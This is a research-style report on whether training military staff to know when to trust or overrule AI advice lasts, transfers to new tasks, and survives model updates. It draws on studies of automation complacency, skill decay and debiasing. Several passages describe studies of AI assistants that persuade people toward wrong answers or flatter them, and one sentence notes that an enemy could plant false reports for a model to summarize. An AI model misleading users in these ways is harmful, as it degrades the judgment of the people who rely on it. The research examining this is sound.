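# Does Training People When to Trust AI Last? Retention, Transfer and Model Updates in Military Decision Support

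## What reliance training teaches and what it means for it to last

Reliance training is instruction or practice that helps people decide when to act on the advice of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system and when to overrule it. Armed forces need it because their staffs now use language models, programs that answer typed requests in prose, for paperwork and planning, and wrong answers read as smoothly as right ones. The research behind such training began with automated alarms and diagnostic aids in cockpits and control rooms. Most studies test people soon after training. It is harder to establish whether the benefit lasts for months and carries over to different work and different software.

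In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a planning officer on a staff course learns that a language model summarizes doctrine well but tends to get the arithmetic wrong in road-movement tables, so she gets used to checking its numbers. A year later, at a division headquarters, she asks a newer version of the model to condense intelligence reports. This version adds correctly, but its typical mistake is to merge two enemy units with similar names, and nobody taught her to look for that.

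*New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective on how language models work and how to build software tools with them. The 130 students took it shortly before they graduated and moved to new units, and nearly two thirds of them had little or no experience of AI in operations. The U.S. Marine Corps' order *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires all active and reserve Marines to take one online course of about 45 minutes, with no annual repeat.

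### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behavior of following its advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still follows the adviser's recommendation, having decided it is the best option available. People also rely on a model to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025).

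How much people say they rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how much they actually do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they took the system's advice, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. A questionnaire that asks trainees about their reliance at the end of a course is therefore a poor test of whether the course worked.

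This matters for military training because much of it aims at the attitude. The US defense department, which now calls itself the War Department, offers its staff free sessions on GenAI.mil, its portal to commercial language models. The sessions are "designed to build confidence in using AI". Confidence is a sensible goal for people who avoid a useful tool, but on its own it makes people more willing to accept bad advice along with good. Reliance training aims for calibrated reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

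Uncalibrated reliance produces two kinds of error. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, defines both for automated aids in general. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when the officer copies a false fuel figure into the order. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no warning, as when she asks the model to flag conflicts in a plan, it flags none, and she looks no further. Complacency, which means checking an aid less than its real error rate warrants, can lead to either error.

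### How researchers measure calibrated reliance

Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance by having a person answer, see the model's advice, and then answer again. They count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. They object to simply measuring how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, because that also counts agreement by coincidence. If an officer has already reached the same correct answer as the model, her agreement doesn't show how she treats advice.

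*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) expresses two measures of reliance as fractions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, counting only cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. The example below uses invented numbers for one officer across 200 cases, under three assumptions about her training.

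| Her first answer | AI advice | Cases | Final answers correct, untrained | Final answers correct, well trained | Final answers correct, merely suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 200 | 158 | 164 | 154 |

Untrained, she has a relative AI reliance of 30 out of 40, or 75%, and a relative self-reliance of 8 out of 20, or 40%. Her final accuracy is 79%, slightly below the 80% she would get by accepting all the AI's advice. Good training raises her relative self-reliance to 70% without changing her relative AI reliance, which brings her accuracy to 82%. A course that taught only suspicion would also raise her relative self-reliance to 70%, but it would cut her relative AI reliance to 50% and her accuracy to 77%. Reporting only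 how much bad advice people caught could therefore make that course look successful.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern, from random ones. If all errors are random, nobody can tell good advice from bad case by case, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the machine. Training on a tool's errors can therefore help only if the tool has an error profile, a pattern of cases in which that version of the tool goes wrong. The trainee learns trust cues, which are features of a case or an answer that she reads as signs that the AI is right or wrong.

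The procedure also makes people's reliance on AI look slightly better than it would be in practice. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a known way to reduce overreliance, and an officer in a hurry is unlikely to write down her own estimate first. Both shares are also hard to compute outside a laboratory or an exercise, because staff work often has no answer key.

The experiments that use these measures draw on a narrow range of participants. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 tested lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI. Ten studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. They write that how reliance develops over time remains under-explored.

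### Telling, exposure and feedback

Telling people that an AI makes mistakes is the cheapest form of reliance training and probably the most common. Marine Corps University instructs staff that they "must verify all AI-generated content". A warning of this kind has a weakness that Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, puts into a formula. The theory, which Trattner has explored in simulations and not yet in an experiment, treats perceived reliability as a weighted average of what people were told and what they have seen:

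perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) ÷ (κ + answers seen)

Here κ is the number of observed answers the statement counts as. Suppose an instructor says that a model errs in one case out of five, and the officer counts this as ten observations. After forty more answers, all correct, her estimate of the model's accuracy is (10 × 0.8 + 40) ÷ 50, or 0.96, so the error rate she expects has dropped from 20% to 4%. In Trattner's setting, an independent explanation reveals every mistake. At a desk, a mistake that nobody notices would count as a correct answer, and the warning would lose its effect even where it was accurate.

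Recent evidence on telling people when to trust AI is not encouraging. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people worked with an AI assistant on a survival-ranking exercise, and an AI-literacy intervention had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. The accuracy of their initial rankings predicted both the accuracy of their final rankings and the quality of the assistant's advice. A conversational model's errors therefore depend partly on what the user types, which makes a general warning harder to apply.

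Exposure lets trainees experience an aid's errors themselves. In the main experiment, which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published in 2008, 24 participants worked on a simulated process-control task. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a follow-up by Bahner and colleagues, describes the setup. The operator supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which has five subsystems that keep oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a sequence of repairs. The operator can check this diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading takes a mouse-click and disappears after ten seconds, so the computer can log exactly what a person looked at before sending the repair order. The method is valuable because researchers can observe complacency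 directly instead of inferring it from mistakes.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed participants to rare failures of the aid during training, then recorded how much information they sampled to verify its recommendations and whether they followed false ones (commission errors). Exposure significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. Commission errors were associated with high complacency, although complacent operators did not always make them. The researchers described exposure as a suitable way to lower the risk, but one that might not eliminate it.

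In a 2006 paper by the same three researchers, as Bahner and colleagues summarize it, the comparison group had also been told that failures might occur, so the benefit came from experiencing false diagnoses rather than from knowing they could occur. The operators exposed to false diagnoses did extra checking only when the aid displayed a diagnosis. During quiet periods they looked at the readings no more than the others did, although checking then would protect against omission errors.

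Later work supports the idea that failures teach more than successes. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that an aid's failures affected its users more strongly than stretches of reliable operation. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), concluded that automation bias, the tendency behind both kinds of error, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", in novices or in experts. This is consistent with the 2008 experiment, in which exposure to failures reduced complacency but did not prevent it, as measured in the test phase that followed training.

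Feedback tells trainees after each decision whether they were right. For language models, the clearest evidence comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Participants (123 undergraduates in the first experiment) answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. With feedback, people went along with the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they could not tell the two apart, and the always-right model persuaded them in 38% of cases and the always-wrong one in 48%. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of error.

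The effect is large, but the participants learned an easier skill than the officer needs. They learned whether to believe a source that was uniformly good or bad, while she has to tell the good answers from the bad ones of a single model that is mostly right. Feedback can help with that too, partly by teaching the subject matter. In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023), 100 people classified images with AI advice, and those who learned more about the task became better at judging when to rely on themselves. Some of the benefit of reliance training may therefore be ordinary expertise, which doesn't depend on a particular tool.

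### Retention and transfer

Retention is the share of a training gain that is still present after a delay:

retention = (delayed score − untrained score) ÷ (immediate score − untrained score)

Suppose untrained people catch 40% of an AI's bad advice, while newly trained people catch 70% and the same trained people catch 55% six months later. Retention, the share of the training gain that remains, is (55 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or one half. Without the untrained score, the drop from 70% to 55% would look like a loss of about a fifth. The 40% figure is realistic, since participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one.

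The untrained score can change, because people who never took the course may also improve over six months of using the tool. If they now catch 50% of bad advice, the course's advantage is 5 points instead of 15, only a sixth of what it was originally. A study can detect this by testing an untrained group at both dates. The calculation also has to cover both reliance measures, since an officer who still catches bad advice after six months may have started to reject good advice too.

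Transfer has the same form, with a new task, tool or setting in place of the delay:

transfer = (trained score in the new setting − untrained score in the new setting) ÷ (immediate score − untrained score in the original setting)

If untrained people catch 50% of bad advice on intelligence summaries, and people trained on movement tables catch 59%, then 9 of the original 30 points carried over, so transfer is 30%.

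A low score for the planning officer a year after her course could have several causes, which call for different remedies. She may have hardly used the tool since and forgotten what she learned, or she may have used it every day, found it nearly always right and stopped checking its output. She may now be using it for intelligence summaries, which may lack the cues she learned from movement tables. A deadline and a night without sleep can keep her from making a check she knows how to make. The conditions in which she uses the tool may have changed, in wartime sometimes because an enemy plants false reports for it to summarize. The developer may have replaced the model with one that makes different errors from those she learned to expect. A colleague who knew where the tool went wrong may also have moved to another post, a loss to the headquarters that testing the officer alone would not reveal.

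## How fast trained judgment fades without practice

An officer who finishes a course on a model's errors and then spends a year in a post without the tool will forget some of what she learned. Psychologists call this skill decay, the loss of trained skills or knowledge after a period of disuse. Armed forces have long been interested in it, partly because reservists may get formal training only once or twice a year but must still perform on active duty. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying in it.

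The figures in this section don't apply to officers who use a model every day. These officers get plenty of practice with the tool, though not necessarily in checking it.

### What makes a skill fade faster or slower

How much skill people lose depends partly on how long they go without practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) collected 189 results from 53 articles, each comparing performance at the end of training with performance after a gap without practice. It measured each loss as an effect size, d, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The loss ranged from a d of −0.01 right after training to −1.4 after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1.4 means that someone who was average at the end of training would later score at about the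 8th percentile of the end-of-training results.

The figure for more than a year is uncertain because it comes from three results covering 275 people. Arthur and colleagues put it at −1.27 in their detailed table. Losses at shorter delays don't rise steadily with time. They average −1.01 for gaps of one to seven days, −0.65 for one to three months and −1.39 for three to six months. People presumably did not recover after the first week, and the studies in each band tested different tasks. The pooled results therefore show that long disuse reduces performance, but they don't give a curve that a training planner could use.

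The type of task also matters. Across all delays, performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. The loss was 1.00 when researchers scored accuracy and 0.32 when they scored speed. Deciding whether to accept a model's answer is a cognitive task in which accuracy counts, so on both comparisons it belongs with the skills that fade more. It may be easier to maintain in one respect, because people can rehearse a mental skill without equipment. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people rehearsed during the gap, so their figures would overstate the loss for an officer who goes back over the course's examples in her head.

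Practice beyond the first success, known as overlearning, slows the loss of skill. If a trainee needs ten attempts to get a task right once, five more are 50% overlearning and ten more are 100%. Earlier reviewers thought overlearning was the most important influence on retention. One study cited by Arthur and colleagues found that extra practice reduced later losses in taking apart and reassembling the M60 machine gun. Arthur and colleagues could hardly test the idea with their own data, because only 30 of the 178 results they analyzed, after removing outliers, included any information on overlearning. Short AI courses probably provide little of it. A trainee who has caught one false total in an exercise has only reached the first success, and a 45-minute online course like the Marine Corps' leaves little time to practice on ten cases.

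Finally, measured retention depends on how researchers test it. People lose slightly less on recognition tests, where they pick out the right answer, than on recall tests, where they have to produce it (0.85 against 0.96). They lose far more when the later test uses a different setting or procedure (2.07 against 0.94), although the larger figure comes from only four results. A multiple-choice quiz in the original classroom would therefore overstate how much officers retain from a reliance course, because on the job they work in a different setting and have to spot errors without a list of options.

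### How much people lose each month

Tatel's meta-analysis is much larger and treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. On accuracy measures, people lost 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular use, and half of their training gain was gone after about 6.5 months. Losing half the gain took about 13 months on speed measures and 11 months on measures that combined speed and accuracy.

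These skills have a motor component. Tatel counted only learned actions that end in a physical movement, such as putting a golf ball or inserting a breathing tube, and excluded multiple-choice tests and spoken answers. Applying the figures to reliance on AI is an extrapolation, because an officer who doubts a fuel figure and looks it up is hardly using a motor skill.

It is hard to say which way this biases the estimate. When Tatel repeated the 1998 analysis using only motor skills from the same period, accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within the first week, compared with about 1.01 in the original, which had included exercises such as memorizing nonsense syllables. People may therefore forget facts, such as "this model gets sums wrong," sooner than they lose trained movements. Other results point to slower loss. Accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory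 tasks, by a difference of 0.11 standard deviations a month, and people tended to retain complex tasks better than simple ones.

### When a refresher falls due

Multiplying the two headline figures for accuracy, a loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month and a loss of half the gain after 6.5 months, gives a wrong estimate of the gain and how fast it fades. It puts half the gain at 0.52 standard deviations and the whole gain at 1.04, which implies that people would keep three quarters of the gain for about three months and almost none of it after a year.

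Tatel reports the starting gain directly, and it is 1.49. The sum goes wrong because the fitted line does not start at the end-of-training score. It starts 0.25 below it, which means that part of the loss appears almost at once. The share of the gain still present is then:

share left = (1.49 − 0.25 − 0.08 × months) ÷ 1.49

Setting the share at 0.75 gives about 1.5 months, so a commander who wanted staff to keep at least three quarters of their training gain would have to schedule a refresher roughly every six weeks. Keeping two thirds would allow about three months between sessions, and keeping half a little over six months. Tatel's own percentages, which come from less rounded figures, are as follows.

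| Months without regular use | Accuracy gain left | Speed gain left | Mixed gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 9 | 36% | 62% | 54% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 15 | 5% | 42% | 39% |

In the previous section's invented case, untrained people catch 40% of an AI's bad advice and newly trained people catch 70%. If that 30-point gain shrank in line with the accuracy column, trained people would catch about 60% after three months, 56% after six and 46% after a year, which is six points more than untrained people.

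### Why the straight line may mislead

Any declining straight line eventually reaches zero, and this one does at about 16 months. Forgetting may instead remove a constant proportion of the remaining gain each month. A curve with that shape and the same halfway point, 6.5 months, would leave 28% of the gain after a year and 8% after two. Three-quarters of the gain would remain at about 2.7 months instead of 1.5, because the curve has no sudden drop at the start. Tatel tried curves, and they fitted the accuracy data better, but they implied that skill rises again at some point during disuse. Tatel judged that implausible and kept the line.

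The studies have little data on the long delays that matter most to planners. Of the 493 delays tested, 44% were shorter than a week. Only 29 were longer than six months, and 14 of those were longer than a year. The length of the delay explained only about 14% of the real variation in accuracy losses between studies, so a training schedule based on average losses can be badly wrong for a particular skill.

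A fixed monthly loss is even harder to apply to a course that teaches less. Suppose reliance training raises performance by only 0.5 standard deviations. Losing 0.25 at once and then 0.08 a month would erase the gain in about three months, whereas a constant proportional loss would still leave half of it after 6.5 months. The motor-skill data don't show which pattern holds for a small gain, so neither is a very safe guide, but the percentages are safer than the raw monthly figure.

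Studies may also understate the loss. People relearn an old skill much faster than they first learned it, and a retention test with several trials lets them relearn during the test. Someone who misses the first putt badly and then sinks nine will still have a good average. Of the 1,352 effect sizes that Tatel coded, 378 showed people doing better after the gap than before it, and 122 of those came from gaps longer than a week. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports an experiment on this problem, in which 150 participants returned after a month to tasks that included simulated air traffic control. Different ways of measuring and analyzing the same performance led to biased conclusions about how much skill people had lost, especially where relearning was involved. An officer's first attempt matters most, because a false figure that she misses on her first day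 back may already be in the order by the time she has relearned the skill.

### Training in judgment, tested again weeks later

The closest evidence on judgment comes from debiasing, training that teaches people to notice and correct common errors in their own reasoning. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency, which had chosen six biases that affect intelligence analysis. Participants either watched a 30-minute video explaining three of the biases or spent about an hour on a detective game. The game led players into the same errors, then showed them how biased their choices had been and gave them practice problems with feedback. Everyone took a test of biased reasoning before training, right after it, and online 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. They also took a test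 of whether they could recognize the biases and tell them apart.

In the table below, the shares kept are calculated from the published averages.

| Training and delay | Fall in bias right after training | Fall in bias at follow-up | Share of fall kept | Share of knowledge gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 75% | 54% |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | All | 45% |
| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 74% | 54% |
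| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 75% | 37% |

People kept at least about three quarters of the improvement in their reasoning for two to three months. Tatel's accuracy line would give 73% at two months and 68% at three. These are quite different kinds of skill, so the similar numbers offer some reassurance about the extrapolation, though the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

Knowledge about the biases faded faster than the change in behavior. Right after training, the video group was better than the game group at naming and distinguishing the biases, but that advantage was gone by the follow-up. In both experiments, the game group was less biased than the video group right after training. It was still less biased at follow-up, clearly at 8 weeks and marginally at 12. A reliance course that tests students on facts about language models may therefore be measuring knowledge that fades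 faster and is less useful than a change in behavior.

The averages also combine very different results for different biases. The game's effect size for confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes, fell from 1.09 to 0.58 in eight weeks. For anchoring, giving too much weight to the first piece of information one sees, it fell only from 0.70 to 0.63 in twelve weeks. Anchoring is perhaps the bias most similar to relying on a model's first answer, but the two are only loosely alike.

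Morewedge and colleagues had no untrained group. They compared each person's scores with that person's own score before training, so some of the lasting improvement could come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of those who completed the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up, and the people who completed it knew it was a test of bias.

A later experiment, reported in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), did not have that last weakness. The researchers offered the first of the two games to graduate business students in Paris. Separately and without announcement, the students' own teachers set them a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Each student had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures.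 The payoffs seemed to favor racing, and only a student who compared two graphs, drawn to different scales, would see that the engine was almost certain to fail at that temperature. Some students happened to play the game before the case, and others were due to play it afterwards.

Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained students. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, not the 29% given in the paper's abstract. The students chose their own training dates, so this was not a true randomized trial, but the difference remained when Sellier and colleagues controlled for grades, work experience and scores on a short reasoning test. The difference was larger among students who played the game within three days before or after the case, where 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained students raced.

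The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than it first appears. Of the students who had trained no more than 11 days before the case, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days before. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the advantage over untrained students shrank from 15.4 points to 9.0, a loss of about two fifths. With only 57 students in the later group, chance could explain the whole drop, but the data are equally compatible with most of the benefit having disappeared.

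The experiments on reliance on AI advice in the previous section include no such follow-up. Any estimate of how much trained judgment remains after six months therefore rests on studies of motor skills, which used long enough delays but tested a different kind of task, and on studies of debiasing, which tested a more similar task but only up to about three months later. Together, these studies make it reasonable to expect substantial loss within six months without practice, but they don't support a precise date.

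### Refreshers that fit the problem

Occasional practice seems to slow the loss considerably. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell by 0.06 standard deviations less per month when people had even infrequent chances to perform the skill during the gap, a difference three quarters as large as the average monthly loss. Some of those chances were earlier retention tests. This fits a long-standing finding in psychology that recalling something strengthens the memory more than hearing it again does. Tatel suggests that testing staff occasionally could bring organizations substantial benefits beyond finding out who has fallen behind.

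A booster of this sort might take the planning officer 15 minutes. She would get a few realistic staff products, some with a planted error, and decide which to accept before seeing the answers. Including products without errors keeps the booster from teaching only suspicion. Her first decisions should be the measure of retention, because by the fourth or fifth case she is relearning.

The other standard remedy is spacing, or spreading practice over days or weeks instead of doing it in one block. The Army staff college's elective comes just before students change units, so a gap in practice may follow it. Moving a few of its 48 hours to the months after students arrive at their new units would provide both spacing and a refresher without adding teaching time. The Marine Corps' order doesn't require its course to be repeated yearly, and the motor-skill figures suggest that even a yearly repeat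 would be too rare, since only about a fifth of an accuracy gain is left after 12 months.

A refresher can also be too limited to restore a skill. Tatel cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the procedures that soldiers had lost. An email reminding staff to verify AI output is even more limited, because it gives them no practice. Refreshers also need new cases, because the model may have changed since the last session.

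## How daily use of a reliable tool wears down checking

Checking can decline even when an officer uses a language model every working day. Nearly every check takes a few minutes and finds nothing, so over the months she makes fewer of them. A refresher on how to check would not address this decline, because she still knows how to compare a figure with its source and remembers that the model makes mistakes.

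### How rarely a check pays off

Suppose a model gets one answer in 50 wrong, and an officer checks one answer in five and spots every error in the answers she checks. She finds one error in every 250 answers. If the model gets only one answer in 200 wrong, she finds one error in every 1,000. At 20 answers a working day, she finds an error every two and a half weeks with the weaker model and every ten weeks with the better one.

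Her experience also makes the tool look more accurate than it is. If she counts every unchecked answer as right, the weaker model seems to err in 0.4% of cases, when it actually errs in 2%. If she cuts back to checking one answer in twenty, its apparent error rate drops to 0.1%.

Some decline in checking is reasonable, though. Over 1,000 answers, the weaker model makes 20 errors, of which she misses 16. The better model makes five, so she would miss fewer errors with it even if she stopped checking altogether. How much checking is worthwhile depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. If each check takes two minutes, finding one error takes an average of 100 minutes with the weaker model and 400 with the better one. Nearly seven hours is too long to catch a misspelled name, but it may be justified for a wrong fuel figure in an order. After hundreds of trivial answers, she may decide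 that checking is a waste of time and treat the fuel figure the same way.

### The founding experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss an automated system's failures. In two experiments, a total of 40 people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 participants. Each person tracked a target with a joystick, kept fuel tanks at the right level and supervised an automated system that watched four gauges. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. The automation corrected either 14 or nine of these faults, and the participant had to catch the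 rest. For some people the automation's success rate stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

The researchers had told everyone that the automation was imperfect and asked them to supervise it. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later period, people with the variable automation caught more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not match the variable group.

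The rarity of errors can't fully explain this result. Among people whose automation had constant reliability, whether the system missed two or seven faults every ten minutes made no significant difference. Those who faced seven had plenty of evidence that watching the gauges was useful. The Navy report suggests that people form a fixed view of a device that always behaves in the same way and don't revise it. If that is right, a mediocre tool that performs consistently can also make people complacent.

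Competition for attention also mattered. When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention and that simple practice does not eliminate it. The review also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, and Parasuraman and Manzey thought training could not prevent it. A second officer reading the same AI-drafted order may therefore miss the same mistake.

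### What a single failure changes

In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, exposing people to failures worked better than the review's verdict on training might suggest. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, offers an explanation based on two feedback loops. Each correct answer raises trust and makes people put less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, they check even less. A failure lowers trust and makes people check more, and its effect is stronger than that of a correct answer.

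They tested the idea on 88 engineering students using the simulated life-support system. Manzey and colleagues report the same experiment as the second of their two experiments, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence. The students practiced for about four hours, passed a test and were warned to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. After five or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one, and the table shows how many students followed it.

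| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing an early failure made students much less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, and among students who had seen no earlier failure, the longer run came with fewer errors. In the two-hour sessions, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and neither group's checking declined significantly. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore the trust lost after a single wrong diagnosis, but students kept checking even as their trust recovered.

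The experiment therefore supports exposing people to failures, but it gives little direct support to the idea that people check a tool less the longer it works reliably. Two hours may be too short for that effect to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months and years at work, and that nobody knows how compressing them into an afternoon changes their size.

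In their first experiment, with 56 other students, people with an automated aid did gradually stop opening readings that were useful but not essential, which the researchers regard as an efficient adjustment. But they also checked the most complex faults less thoroughly. Verifying these meant intervening in the system and watching the effect, and people whose aid carried out the repairs for them were especially likely to skip that step. Similarly, a staff officer might still glance at a total but no longer open the document behind it.

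People can also keep opening the relevant readings after they have stopped paying attention to them. In that first experiment, 18 people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. Only the people who caught the error spent much longer than usual on those readings. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had opened everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice, and four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. A log of which sources an officer opened would not show this decline.

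### Experienced professionals and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
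|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still lost 37 percentage points. The study doesn't show how much of the drop came from the ten correct suggestions, because every radiologist saw them. Sánchez also notes that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

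A smaller study in the same review tested omission errors. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

Professionals trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI-literacy program. Those who received language-model suggestions containing deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than colleagues who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the program reduced the effect of the errors.

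### Why feedback helps, and why staff seldom get it

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback adjusted their reliance within a few conversations. When participants disagreed with an assistant that was always right, they came to agree with it in 80% of first conversations and 95% of fourth ones. With an assistant that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Participants in a second experiment, who got no feedback, rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often but followed it just as readily.

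Even in the laboratory, feedback didn't stop the always-wrong assistant from persuading 61% of people on the final question, which they felt unsure about. With a tool that errs once in 200 answers, feedback would be positive 199 times out of 200. It would match the officer's trust to the tool's average quality, which could lead her to check less.

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why clear feedback is probably uncommon outside experiments, which apply well to staff work. People ask a model about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its errors. The outcome may come late or have several causes. A fuel estimate can be checked only once the vehicles move, and a shortage could result just as well from a detour as from a bad estimate. Some questions never get an answer, such as what an enemy commander intended or whether a rejected plan would have worked. Exercises are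 the main exception, because the people who run them can know the correct answer in advance.

### Losing the knowledge that checking needs

Daily use may also weaken the officer's grasp of the subject. If the model has drafted every movement table for a year, she may no longer notice that a road march is impossibly fast, however carefully she looks. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that people may not notice this kind of loss. Someone who does a task with AI keeps producing good work and may take that as proof of her own skill, whereas someone who has stopped doing the task knows she is out of practice.

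The argument is theoretical and draws partly on aviation. In one cited study, pilots who had spent most of their careers flying with a high level of automation were rusty but had largely kept their skills at scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next steps and recognizing instrument failures. Checking a model's answer depends on mental skills like these.

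Sánchez describes a more recent study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers, which compared their unaided colonoscopies in the three months before and after AI detection came into routine use. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the difference. In the life-support experiments, by contrast, students who worked with a diagnostic aid for a few hours became no worse at diagnosing faults by themselves, although those whose aid also carried out the repairs did not improve at manual control, while the others did.

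Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people when they get no feedback. In the two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the first conversations concerned questions that participants had answered with great confidence. The assistant talked them out of wrong answers 84% of the time and out of right answers 57% of the time. On questions where they had little confidence, it was about as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. An officer who loses her grasp of movement planning would more often have little confidence in her own answers.

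### Planted errors, spot checks and work by hand

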